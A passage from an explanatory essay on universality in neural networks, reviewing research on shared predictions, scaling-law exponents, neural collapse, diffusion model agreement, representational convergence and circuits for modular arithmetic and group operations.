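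Some of this agreement comes from the set-up, because nearly every run starts near ignorance and every successful run ends near truth. To test the effect of the starting point, Mao and colleagues first trained some networks on random labels, which moved them far from ignorance. These networks quickly joined the usual region once they were trained on the correct labels. Mao and colleagues suggest that networks of all kinds learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last. None of the networks took the shortest route from ignorance to truth, along which predictions for every image would improve at the same rate.

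They trace the low dimensionality partly to the structure of typical datasets and partly to the common starting point. Their evidence about the data is mixed. They trained networks on artificial inputs, some with a few strong directions and many weak ones, and others with equal strength in every direction. Ten coordinates accounted for 87% of the stress for both kinds, so the uneven structure of natural data isn't needed for low dimensionality, though it did make networks from very different starting points converge quickly.

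The networks differed much more on photographs they hadn't trained on:

| Network | Weights (millions) | Median training error | Median test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3.8 | 1.5% | 39.7% |
| Vision transformer | 9.5 | 0.3% | 32.7% |
| Small residual | 0.3 | 0.6% | 17.6% |
| AllCNN (convolutional) | 0.4 | 0.1% | 15.4% |
| ConvMixer (convolutional) | 0.6 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Large residual | 43.9 | 0.0% | 9.6% |

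On the test photographs, three coordinates accounted for 63% of the stress, and networks with the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes. The seed and most training settings therefore have almost no effect on a network's predictions, at least in the ranges Mao and colleagues tried, but the architecture does matter.

### Where the exponents might come from

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, try to derive the exponents of scaling laws. They start from an infinitely wide network whose outputs follow a Gaussian process, and write its output as a sum of patterns, numbered from strongest to weakest. They assume that the strength of pattern k, λₖ, falls as k^(−(1+α)), and that the square of its contribution to the correct answers falls as k^(−(1+β)). After training on P examples, the network has learned a fraction λₖ/(λₖ +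 κ/P) of pattern k, where κ sets the amount of noise in training. It learns the strong patterns almost completely and the weak ones hardly at all, with the boundary near k = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)). If α is 0.2, ten times as much data multiplies that k by about 6.8.

Their renormalization step removes the weakest patterns from the description by averaging over them, then renumbers the rest to fill the original range. They repeat this step until only the patterns the network can learn are left. A pattern's rank plays the role that distance plays in a magnet, which gives this model the scale that networks otherwise lack.

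Two parameters are relevant. P/κ sets the boundary, and U measures how far the network departs from a Gaussian process, for example because its width is finite or its loss is not the squared error. The growth rate of U depends on the quantity we calculate. In the case treated most fully, where β = 1 + α, the rate lies between 2β − 1 and 2β. With α = 0.2 this is between 1.4 and 2.4, so U grows throughout the range.

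Two networks that differ in U become more alike as the dataset grows, and both approach the Gaussian process, which is the fixed point here. U is a relevant parameter, so a small difference in it grows under renormalization and would normally make two systems behave differently. But more data makes more patterns learnable, so the renormalization stops sooner and U grows less. The equations have no ordinary counterpart of the Ising fixed point, because they change with the scale.

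In the limit of large P, one part of the loss falls as P^(−β/(1+α)) and another as P^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the values Peraza Coppola and colleagues use in their simulations, the exponents are 0.25 and about 0.17. The corrections from U disappear slowly. The most persistent one falls as P^(−0.33) and the leading part of the loss as about P^(−0.17), so a thousandfold increase in data makes the correction only about three times smaller relative to the leading part. Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that such corrections may be significant at any realistic amount of data, so two networks could have the same exponent in the limit but different measured ones.

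On this account, networks share an exponent if they share α and β, much as magnets share one if they have the same dimension and symmetry. Since α depends on both the data and the architecture, some architectures can have the same exponent and others different ones. Different exponents would fit the changes of order that Tay and colleagues found, though their result doesn't test the theory.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues have not yet tested the exponents on practical networks. Their simulations use a linear model and artificial data built to have power-law patterns. The results agreed with the theory better than with the plain Gaussian formula. In one simulation, a model trained on 500 examples matched one trained on 1,000 once they adjusted κ and U as the renormalization prescribes. They used CIFAR-10 photographs only to check their assumptions about the patterns in real data. The theory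 also assumes strong regularization, under which it predicts the same loss on training data and on new data, so it can't describe a gap like the one between 1.5% and 39.7% for the fully connected networks in the table.

A direct test would be to measure α and β for a convolutional network and a transformer on the same photographs, calculate the exponent for each, and compare it with the measured learning curve. If the two networks had the same α and β but their measured exponents still differed however much data they were trained on, the theory would be wrong about those networks.

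## Do simplified models of training explain what large networks do?

Other theorists simplify training differently from Peraza Coppola and colleagues, and some of their models match practical networks closely. Batterman and Rice would ask the same three questions about these models as about the lattice gas: why the features the model keeps are necessary for the behaviour, why the other details don't matter, and why such different networks share those features.

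We can have three kinds of reason to think that a detail doesn't matter. A theorist may assume it by leaving the detail out of the model. An experimenter may observe it by changing the detail and finding the same behaviour. A theorist may also derive it by including the detail in the equations and showing that its effect vanishes, and only this derivation explains why the detail doesn't matter.

### Neural collapse

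The last layer of a classifier scores an image's representation against one weight vector per class and picks the class with the highest score. Engineers often keep training after the network classifies every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how the last-layer representations change during this period.

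They found that the representations of images in the same class gather around the class average. Measured from the average of all classes, the class averages approach equal lengths, with equal angles between them, so they approach the corners of a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. If C vectors of length 1 add up to zero and every pair has the same angle θ, then C + C(C − 1) cos θ = 0, so cos θ = −1/(C − 1). The angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. The last layer's weight vectors also line up with the class averages, so the network ends up choosing the class whose average is nearest.

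Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks from three architecture families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. For each pairing of family and dataset, they studied the network with the lowest test error, and they report the same trends in every case. This is good evidence that depth and the pattern of connections don't matter to these trends, but all three families are convolutional, and every class had the same number of training images. Collapse is also a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that its characteristics appear before the network fits all its training data and strengthen gradually afterwards.

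The unconstrained-features model explains the simplex by treating the representation of each training image as a free variable, as if the earlier layers could produce any vector. The calculation is short if we use the squared error, with a target score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. We choose the representations and the last layer's weights to minimize half the total squared error plus T/2 times the sum of the squares of all the weights and all the entries of the representations, where T sets the strength of the penalty.

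For any fixed weights, the problem is the same for every image in a class, and the penalty guarantees that it has only one solution, so all the images in the class get the same representation. When we also solve for the weights, a class with n images gets a score of 1 − T/√n for the correct answer if √n is greater than T, and 0 otherwise. If the classes are equal in size, their representations have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another, and each weight vector points along its own class's representation. Subtracting the average of the class vectors then gives the simplex. The calculation for cross-entropy, the loss that Papyan and colleagues used, is longer but also leads to a simplex.

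The simplified model shows that the behaviour depends on conditions such as equal class sizes. If T is 5, the correct score is 0.9 for a class with 2,500 images and 0.5 for a class with 100, while a class with 25 images or fewer gets no representation of its own. The layer must also be wide enough, because a simplex with C corners needs C − 1 dimensions. A language model that chooses among 50,000 possible next tokens can't form one in a layer of 4,000 units. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) describes a generalized hypothesis for such cases, in which the class vectors spread evenly over a sphere instead of having equal angles between them.

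But the model doesn't explain why the architecture is irrelevant. It replaces the layers that differ between a VGG and a ResNet with free variables, so it assumes that those differences don't matter. It also has no variables for images outside the training set, so it can't predict how a network will classify them. For example, Mao and colleagues' convolutional networks could all have collapsed on their training images and still differed in test error as much as they did.

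In 2025 Peter Súkeník, Christoph Lampert and Marco Mondelli supplied part of the missing argument. They analysed deep residual networks and transformers trained with a penalty on the weights, and proved that the solutions with the lowest loss are approximately collapsed. The approximation improves as the networks get deeper. So for these networks, theorists have derived what the simpler model assumes, that the details don't matter. But the proof doesn't show that training finds these solutions.

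### Neural quadratic forms

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, study the early part of training and keep the architecture in their equations. They start from the fact that most layers repeat one kind of part, such as hidden units in an ordinary layer, heads in an attention layer, or channels in a convolutional layer. Swapping two heads along with all their weights does not change the output.

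Let wᵢ be the list of weights in part i, and f the layer's output for an input x. If training starts with small weights, we can expand f around zero:

f = f₀ + Σᵢ gᵢ·wᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢᵀHᵢⱼwⱼ + terms of third order and higher

Here f₀ is the output when all the weights are zero, and gᵢ and Hᵢⱼ are the first and second derivatives of f at that point. Ziyin and colleagues assume that if all the weights in a part are zero, the gradient for that part is also zero, whatever the other parts are doing. A hidden unit that contributes vφ(u·x) meets this condition if φ(0) = 0, because the gradient for v is φ(u·x) and the gradient for u is proportional to v. It follows that every gᵢ is zero and that Hᵢⱼ is zero whenever i and j differ. Because the parts are interchangeable, the remaining matrices Hᵢᵢ are all equal. If we write A(x) for half of their common value, we get

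f ≈ f₀ + Σᵢ wᵢᵀA(x)wᵢ

The architecture now affects the output only through A(x), which Ziyin and colleagues call the structure matrix. For a layer of hidden units, the sum is φ′(0) Σᵢ vᵢ(uᵢ·x), where φ′(0) is the slope of the activation function at zero. Tanh and sine both have a slope of 1 at zero, so they give the same A(x).

For an attention layer, the sum depends only on the average of the input's positions. The query and key weights, which determine how much attention each position gets, first appear in the fourth-order terms. Under the quadratic approximation, a layer of hidden units becomes a linear function of its input, and an attention head can't pick out one word from the rest. The approximation therefore can't describe an induction circuit, which has to find an earlier copy of the current word.

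With this formula, training depends on the weights only through the matrix M = Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ, whose size doesn't depend on the number of parts. So two layers of different widths produce the same outputs throughout training if they start with the same M and are trained on the same data in the same order. In the simplest solvable cases, M splits into separate features, and the strength z of each one follows dz/dt = z(r − Cz), the equation for a population growing towards a limit. The growth rate r depends on how strongly the feature is related to the correct answers, and C limits its final strength.

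A feature with growth rate r that starts at a small strength ε reaches half its final strength at about time (1/r) ln(r/(Cε)). In one simulation, Ziyin and colleagues used five features with growth rates of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and set C to 1 and ε to 10⁻⁵. The formula gives times of about 12, 22, 41, 75 and 140. The loss dropped at each of these times and stayed nearly flat between them.

With many features, the drops can merge into a smooth power law. Suppose the growth rate of feature k falls as k^(−a) and its share of the loss falls as k^(−b). By time t the network has learned the features up to roughly k = t^(1/a), and the rest contribute a loss proportional to t^(−(b−1)/a). If a is 0.8 and b is 2, the loss falls as t^(−1.25). Ziyin and colleagues say that they assume the power laws in a and b, and that they don't know whether realistic data and architectures produce them.

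They tested the approximation in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Hidden-unit, convolutional and attention layers learning a target that has the quadratic form | Nearly exact match with small starting weights, visible departure with larger ones |
| Tanh network learning to imitate another tanh network | Match for about the first 100 of 2,000 steps |
| Hidden-unit, convolutional and attention layers sorting 4,000 handwritten digits into odd and even | Indistinguishable training loss and test accuracy |
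| Four-layer network and two-layer attention model with small starting weights | Good match with two quadratic forms in sequence, but not with one |
| Tanh network with inputs designed to produce power laws | Loss falls with roughly the predicted exponents |
| Standard tanh network on the raw input | No power law |

The test with a quadratic target is weaker than it looks, because the approximation can represent that target exactly. The test with two tanh networks is more informative. The omitted terms are of third order or higher in the weights. Unlike the irrelevant parameters in renormalization, these terms matter more as training continues, because the weights grow.

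Ziyin and colleagues derived why much of the architecture doesn't matter early in training and showed where the rest matters. They can also explain why different networks share the necessary feature, since engineers build layers by repeating parts. But the theorem requires a function that is smooth at zero weights, which excludes ReLU, and layers with bias terms or normalization need separate treatment. Most large networks have at least one of these. The experiments used small models, so it is still unknown whether the quadratic form describes a large language model at any stage of training.

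### Diffusion models

If a diffusion model adds no further randomness while it removes noise, the starting noise determines the picture. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, gave the same noise to seven models trained on CIFAR-10, including UNets and a transformer. They used a network that detects copied images to compare 10,000 pairs of pictures for each pair of models. Even the two least similar models produced nearly the same picture 70% of the time.

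Other kinds of image generator rarely agree like this, and diffusion models don't agree on every task. When Zhang and colleagues used diffusion models to fill in missing parts of pictures, networks of the same type, whether UNets or transformers, agreed with each other, but agreement between the two types was much lower. They suggest that this task may give the networks inputs unlike those they trained on. The finding that architecture doesn't matter therefore applies to a particular use of these models.

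A simple derivation shows why perfectly trained models would agree. The noisy image is φ = √α·y + √(1 − α)·(noise), where y is the original and α falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. The best estimate of the original is an average of all the training images, with image y weighted in proportion to exp(−‖φ − √α·y‖²/(2(1 − α))). This formula contains the training images but no property of the network, so any network that reached the lowest possible loss would give the same estimate. As the noise decreases, one weight approaches 1 and the estimate becomes a copy of a training image. Zhang and colleagues found that large networks trained on few images do behave this way.

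With more training images, the models still agree but produce new pictures, so they can't be following this formula. Zhang and colleagues think the models learn the distribution that the training images come from. As evidence, they trained one model on pictures generated by another, and 80% of the new model's pictures nearly matched the first model's. On this view, the models agree because they all approximate the same distribution, but this doesn't explain how they learn it from a limited number of images.

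*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives the new pictures from two constraints on convolutional networks. The first is locality: the estimate for each pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. The second is translation symmetry: the network applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output. The best estimate under these constraints has the same form as the weighted average above, but it compares the patch around each pixel with every patch of the training images. Distant pixels can then follow different training images, which produces a mosaic of patches.

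In the simplest example, the training set has one black image and one white one, and each patch is three pixels by three. A finished image can be any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. Stripes two pixels wide are allowed, because six of the nine pixels in each patch match the centre, but stripes one pixel wide are not. If we divide a 32-by-32 image into 16 vertical bands two pixels wide and colour each band black or white, we get 65,536 allowed images from two training images.

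Kamb and Ganguli compared the theory with trained networks image by image, using the same starting noise for both. The table gives the median r² over 100 images, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives the networks' match with the formula that only reproduces training images.

| Network | Training images | r² with local theory | r² with memorizing formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
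| UNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| UNet with attention | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| ResNet | CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| UNet | CelebA (faces) | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The theory also accounts for some of the models' mistakes. Models trained on pictures of clothes sometimes generate trousers with three legs, and the theory often produces the same faulty picture from the same noise. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so the part of the picture that is becoming one leg has no information about how many others there are.

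*Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) asks whether a universal theory of such new pictures is possible, and presents Kamb and Ganguli's account as a potential mechanism. The account has the right form for a universality explanation. Like the explanation of the lattice gas, it relies on locality and a symmetry, and it shows why two convolutional networks with different layers should produce similar pictures. The results for faces show what happens when the symmetry fails. The UNet's receptive field covers the whole image, so the network can work out where each pixel is, but the ResNet's covers only 17 by 17 pixels. When Kamb and Ganguli dropped the symmetry from the theory, the match rose to 0.90 for the UNet's faces and fell to 0.90 for the ResNet's.

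However, they had to measure the patch size in the trained networks at each stage of noise removal and cannot predict it. The theory therefore includes any effect of the architecture on patch size only as a fitted number. They have derived that the other details of a convolutional network don't matter once we know the patch size, but not that two architectures will use the same size.

The derivation also doesn't cover the most striking agreement, between UNets and transformers. Attention lets a transformer use the whole image at once, so its design doesn't restrict it to small patches. It may learn to work locally anyway, because nearby pixels in photographs are strongly related and so are the most useful for removing noise. If so, the data would explain the locality that Kamb and Ganguli attribute to the architecture. We could test this by applying the same rearrangement to the pixels of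 every training image, so that related pixels are no longer neighbours. A transformer that learns locality from the data should then rely on the related pixels wherever they are, while a convolutional network with a small field of view could not use those that fall outside it.

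## Do different networks learn the same representations?

A UNet and a transformer that generate the same image from the same noise may still have quite different internal activity. Since their units don't correspond one to one, researchers compare how each network relates the inputs to one another. If a cat and a dog produce similar activity in one network and a truck produces very different activity, we can check whether the same is true in the other.

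### Three ways to compare

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of similarities. For each input i, we take the list of numbers xᵢ that the units produce and subtract the average list over all the inputs. The product Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ then measures how similar inputs i and j are in the first network, and Lᵢⱼ is the same quantity for the second. The score is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

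which is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating a representation or enlarging all of it doesn't change the score, but stretching it in one direction does.

Nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information. For each input, we list its k closest inputs in each network, find the fraction the two lists share, and average this over all inputs. The score depends on which inputs are closest but not on how close they are.

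Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. We take the activity at some layer of the first network, pass it through a small linear layer trained for the purpose, and feed the result into the later layers of the second. If the combined network performs well, the two representations are compatible.

These measures can disagree even about four images and two units:

| Image | Network A | Network B | Network C |
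|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 1) | (6, 5) | (5, 6) |
| Dog | (3, −1) | (6, −5) | (5, −6) |
| Car | (−3, 1) | (−6, 5) | (−5, 6) |
| Truck | (−3, −1) | (−6, −5) | (−5, −6) |

The averages are already zero. In network A, the dot products of the cat with the cat, dog, car and truck are 10, 8, −8 and −10. In network B they are 61, 11, −11 and −61. The other three images give the same numbers in a different order, so CKA for A and B is 1,396/√(328 × 7,684), or about 0.88. For A and C it is 0.66.

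The cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in A and B but the car in C. With k = 1, the overlap is therefore 1 for A and B and 0 for the other two pairs, even though B and C have a CKA of 0.94. Stitching, however, would work perfectly for every pair. For example, doubling the first number and multiplying the second by five turns A into B.

Theory gives some reason to expect the kind of agreement that stitching detects. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Roeder and co-authors that models which end in a linear layer and learn by prediction have representations that are identifiable up to an invertible linear map. This is enough for stitching, but it doesn't determine the distances between representations or which ones are nearest neighbours.

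### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The strongest claim about shared representations comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

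Part of their evidence comes from earlier stitching experiments. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together a network trained on ImageNet objects and one trained on photographs of places, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Merullo and co-authors later connected an image model to a language model with a single linear layer, and the combination could answer questions about pictures.

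Huh and colleagues then compared 78 image models by nearest-neighbour overlap, using ten neighbours among 1,000 photographs. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks were also more similar to one another. To compare image models with language models, they used 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten closest pictures in the image model and the ten closest captions in the language model, then counted the matches. Language models that predicted text better had more matches with the image models.

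The highest score was about 0.16, so on average about 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference that needs explaining.

They offer three reasons for convergence. Each new task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that suit a network that can do many tasks. Larger networks are more likely to be able to form the best representation, if there is one. And although a larger network has more ways to fit the same data, deep networks are biased towards simple fits, which should lead them to similar ones.

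The argument from many tasks is weaker than it looks, because a linear last layer can compute exactly the same answers from networks A, B and C in the table. Adding more tasks of that kind would therefore not favour any one of them. If inputs have the same neighbours in different real networks, something besides the tasks must cause this, perhaps the bias towards simplicity.

### Correcting for size

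Huh and colleagues compared nearest neighbours partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend in their early tests. They argue that CKA is too strict, since it may not matter exactly how similar two very different things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found another problem, that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike.

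One cause is width. Vectors of many independent random numbers are nearly at right angles and nearly equal in length. The tables of products for two wide networks with unrelated activity therefore look alike, with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. For n inputs and two networks of d units with independent, normally distributed activity, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.2 for networks of 256 units and 0.8 for networks of 4,096. Real activity is less evenly spread, so the effect should be smaller. Nearest-neighbour overlap is much less vulnerable, because its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width.

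The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs to compare, so their highest score tends to be higher by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each picture is paired with the wrong text, and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They do this a few hundred times and take the score τ that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. A raw score s above τ becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and any other score becomes zero. For example, if τ is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes a calibrated score of 0.17.

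They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models from the original study. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the scores correlated with the ability of the language model:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (distance left after rotating one representation onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
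| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models. The table doesn't rule out a remaining trend in CKA, where the correlation is 0.45, though Gröger and colleagues see no systematic rise in the calibrated scores. The trend in nearest neighbours hardly changed. But when they used a version of CKA sensitive only to short distances, the agreement disappeared. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

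### How much agreement is left?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, since CKA is global and uses distances, whereas nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores them. To separate the two differences, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it connects all the inputs using the set of links with the smallest total length, then counts the links the two networks share.

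This measure ranked the 204 pairs in nearly the same order as nearest-neighbour overlap, and after calibration all the pairs still agreed more than expected by chance. You and colleagues then gave less weight to a shared link when the two networks disagreed about its length. At one setting, a 10% disagreement reduced a link's weight to 39%, and the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for the global links. With a tolerance ten times stricter, the average score fell to about 6% for both. The trend with model size flattened as the tolerance got stricter.

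Any strict enough tolerance would make the scores fall, so the drop is less dramatic than it seems. Scores like these would arise if the length of a shared link typically differed by 15 to 20% between the two networks. The flattening is more informative, because it means that distances don't match much better between larger models than between smaller ones.

A more serious objection is that the set of pictures was too small. With only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may simply be the few other vehicles in the set. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched among 15 million pictures instead. For one image model and one language model, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures. This is still far above chance. Agreement between two models of the same kind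 of data, such as two image models, persisted when the set grew in the same way.

The score for pictures and text stayed stable in larger sets only when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the set's size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1%, so the agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local is probably agreement about broad categories. The spanning links of You and colleagues also come from 1,024 pictures, and we don't know whether they would hold in a larger set. Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend with better language models levels off among recent models.

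*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure, and that there is no consensus on what the networks would be converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across kinds of data, but objects to Huh and colleagues' claim that the endpoint is a probability distribution over events in the world, because a distribution isn't a representation and so representations can't converge to one.

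*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind, which is that a correlation doesn't determine whether a pattern of activity represents dogs, fur, or either one, as with the fur and dog detectors that Olah and colleagues describe. Two networks could therefore score highly on every measure above without representing the same thing. To find out whether they do, we would have to see what each network uses the pattern for, which is a question about its algorithm.

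### Structure in the data

Huh and colleagues explain the convergence by the way things occur together in the world. Contrastive learning, a common way to train image models, teaches a network to tell observations that occur close together from observations chosen at random. In an idealized case, the best representation has

xₐ·x_b = ln[P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If snow and sledges each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, the logarithm is ln 50, or about 3.9. For unrelated things it is zero.

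The formula contains no property of the network. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, the probabilities are also the same for pictures and text, so an image model and a language model would end up with the same table of products. As a partial test, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they appear near each other in photographs, and colour words by how similar their representations are in language models. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours.

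Language models often represent the months of the year in a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this shape from word statistics for simple word-embedding models. In English text, how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are, so January is related to March much as May is to July. Any table with this symmetry breaks down into sines and cosines of the position in the year. The embedding models learn the strongest components of the table, and the strongest pair, one sine and one cosine, places the months 30° apart on a circle. The weaker components repeat two or more times a year and add ripples to the circle.

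The predicted shapes closely matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal activity of a large language model. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, the months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate size. They attribute this to other words whose use varies with the season. For example, "snow" might occur more often with January and "beach" with July, and words like these contain enough information to put the months in order.

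We can derive the shape from the statistics of the text for word embeddings, but for large language models we know only that the shape matches.

### Training that removes the differences

In some simple networks, training itself makes the representations agree. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) study deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps. They prove that two such networks of different widths and depths, trained on different data by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), end with the same representation up to a rotation in every pair of layers. Most lowest-loss solutions don't have this property, but SGD estimates the loss from a few random examples at a time, and the resulting noise pushes the weights towards the solutions that do.

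*Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) first stated the theorem, for networks whose layers are all wide enough, and concluded that the starting weights don't matter. Ziyin and Chuang say their proof suggests at least six ways the agreement could break. Practical networks also don't agree this well. Lenc and Vedaldi found that late layers were less interchangeable than early ones, and Huh and colleagues had to search for the best-matching layers.

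The two explanations answer different parts of the pattern question. Karkada and colleagues explain why the months form a circle. The shape comes from the statistics of the text, and any model that learns them accurately enough will show it. They don't show that every architecture learns these statistics, so for large models they observe that architecture doesn't matter but don't derive it. Ziyin and Chuang do derive it, but only for linear networks, where the terms for width and depth drop out of the final representation.

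The explanations also lead to different predictions. Suppose we replaced SGD with gradient descent on the whole dataset, which has no noise. If the data alone determine the representation, well-trained networks should still agree. If the noise of SGD produces the agreement, networks with different starting weights should reach different solutions. We could also replace each month name in a body of text with one chosen at random, so that the statistics no longer reflected the order of the months. If the data alone determine the representation, the circle should then disappear from models of every architecture.

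Simon and colleagues think the evidence from more realistic networks points to the data as the source of similar representations. The weak agreement between image and text networks fits this view fairly well. In an example from Koepke and colleagues, the picture closest to a photograph of a car shows another car in the same pose, while the closest caption describes the same model of car, whatever its pose. Both networks group cars together because pictures and captions both identify cars, but the caption doesn't mention the pose.

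If missing information were the only cause of the disagreement, longer captions should reduce it. Huh and colleagues found higher scores with more detailed captions, but Koepke and colleagues found that richer captions did not produce fine-grained agreement. Image models and language models may therefore organize the same information differently. For example, one might give more weight to pose and the other to the name of the car. Similarly, networks B and C in the table both contain the same two distinctions, but C gives slightly more weight to the second.

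## Do networks that behave alike compute in the same way?

Two networks can give the same answers, and even have similar representations, but reach those answers by different steps. In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed that analogous features and circuits form in different networks, which is a claim about the steps. They had good evidence that some units in one network, InceptionV1, detect curves. They generated images that made such a unit respond strongly, tested it on artificial curves, rotated photographs until it stopped responding, and set weights by hand to build a detector that behaved much like the learned one. In other networks they had found matching units, both for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse detail, but they had not yet found matching weights.

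They explained why this matters by imagining a world in which every species had cells with completely different parts, so that biologists might study only a few important species. If networks share features, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If not, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope that those don't change every year.

The claim is hard to test on image networks because nobody knows in advance what algorithm a good one should use. Researchers have therefore turned to small arithmetic tasks, whose mathematics they understand completely.

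### Adding on a circle

The most popular task is modular addition. Given two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, the network must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 is 1. Each input starts with an arbitrary list of adjustable numbers, called its embedding, so the network has to learn from examples that 4 comes after 3.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and co-authors worked out how a small transformer does this for p = 113. It works in three steps:

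1. The embedding of a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. This places the p inputs at equal distances round a circle.
2. The network multiplies these numbers to add the angles. It uses cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates the score cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This equals cos(w(a + b − c)), which is greatest when c is the correct remainder.

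The network never has to divide by p, because going once round the circle leads back to the same point.

With a single frequency, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the best wrong answers. If p = 59 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the answers on either side of it score 0.994. Networks therefore add the scores from several frequencies. With frequencies of 3, 15 and 17, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer about 1.94.

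*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found circles of this kind. It also notes that the circles contradict neural collapse, which would spread 59 answers over 58 dimensions, whereas a circle needs only two dimensions and keeps neighbouring answers close together.

### From numbers to shuffles

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) showed that this method is a special case of a more general one. The numbers in modular addition form a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the same set. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, since one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle.

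We can give each shuffle a matrix so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Mathematicians call this a representation of the group, but we call it a matrix code to avoid confusion with a network's representations. In modular addition, the matrix for a rotates a plane by the angle wa, so its entries are the sines and cosines above. To combine a and b, the network multiplies their matrices. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer c and adds up the diagonal entries. This total is greatest when c is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix.

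Chughtai and colleagues first examined one network trained on the shuffles. Its output scores depended mainly on two codes, one that records only whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps and one made of 4-by-4 matrices. Scores built from these two codes alone gave a test loss 70% lower than the network's own scores. Removing the product of the 4-by-4 matrices from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from random guessing.

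They then studied seven groups, using two architectures and four seeds for each, and trained 50 more networks on the five-card shuffles with different seeds. They found the same method throughout, but the codes varied. Most of the 50 networks learned the even-or-odd code and the 4-by-4 code. Some learned other codes, but none learned the 6-by-6 code. The networks also differed in how many codes they learned and in what order. Transformers learned fewer codes than simpler networks, despite having more weights.

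Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles but carry them out in somewhat arbitrary ways. They reject strong universality, the claim that similarly trained networks all learn the same features and circuits.

### Clocks and pizzas

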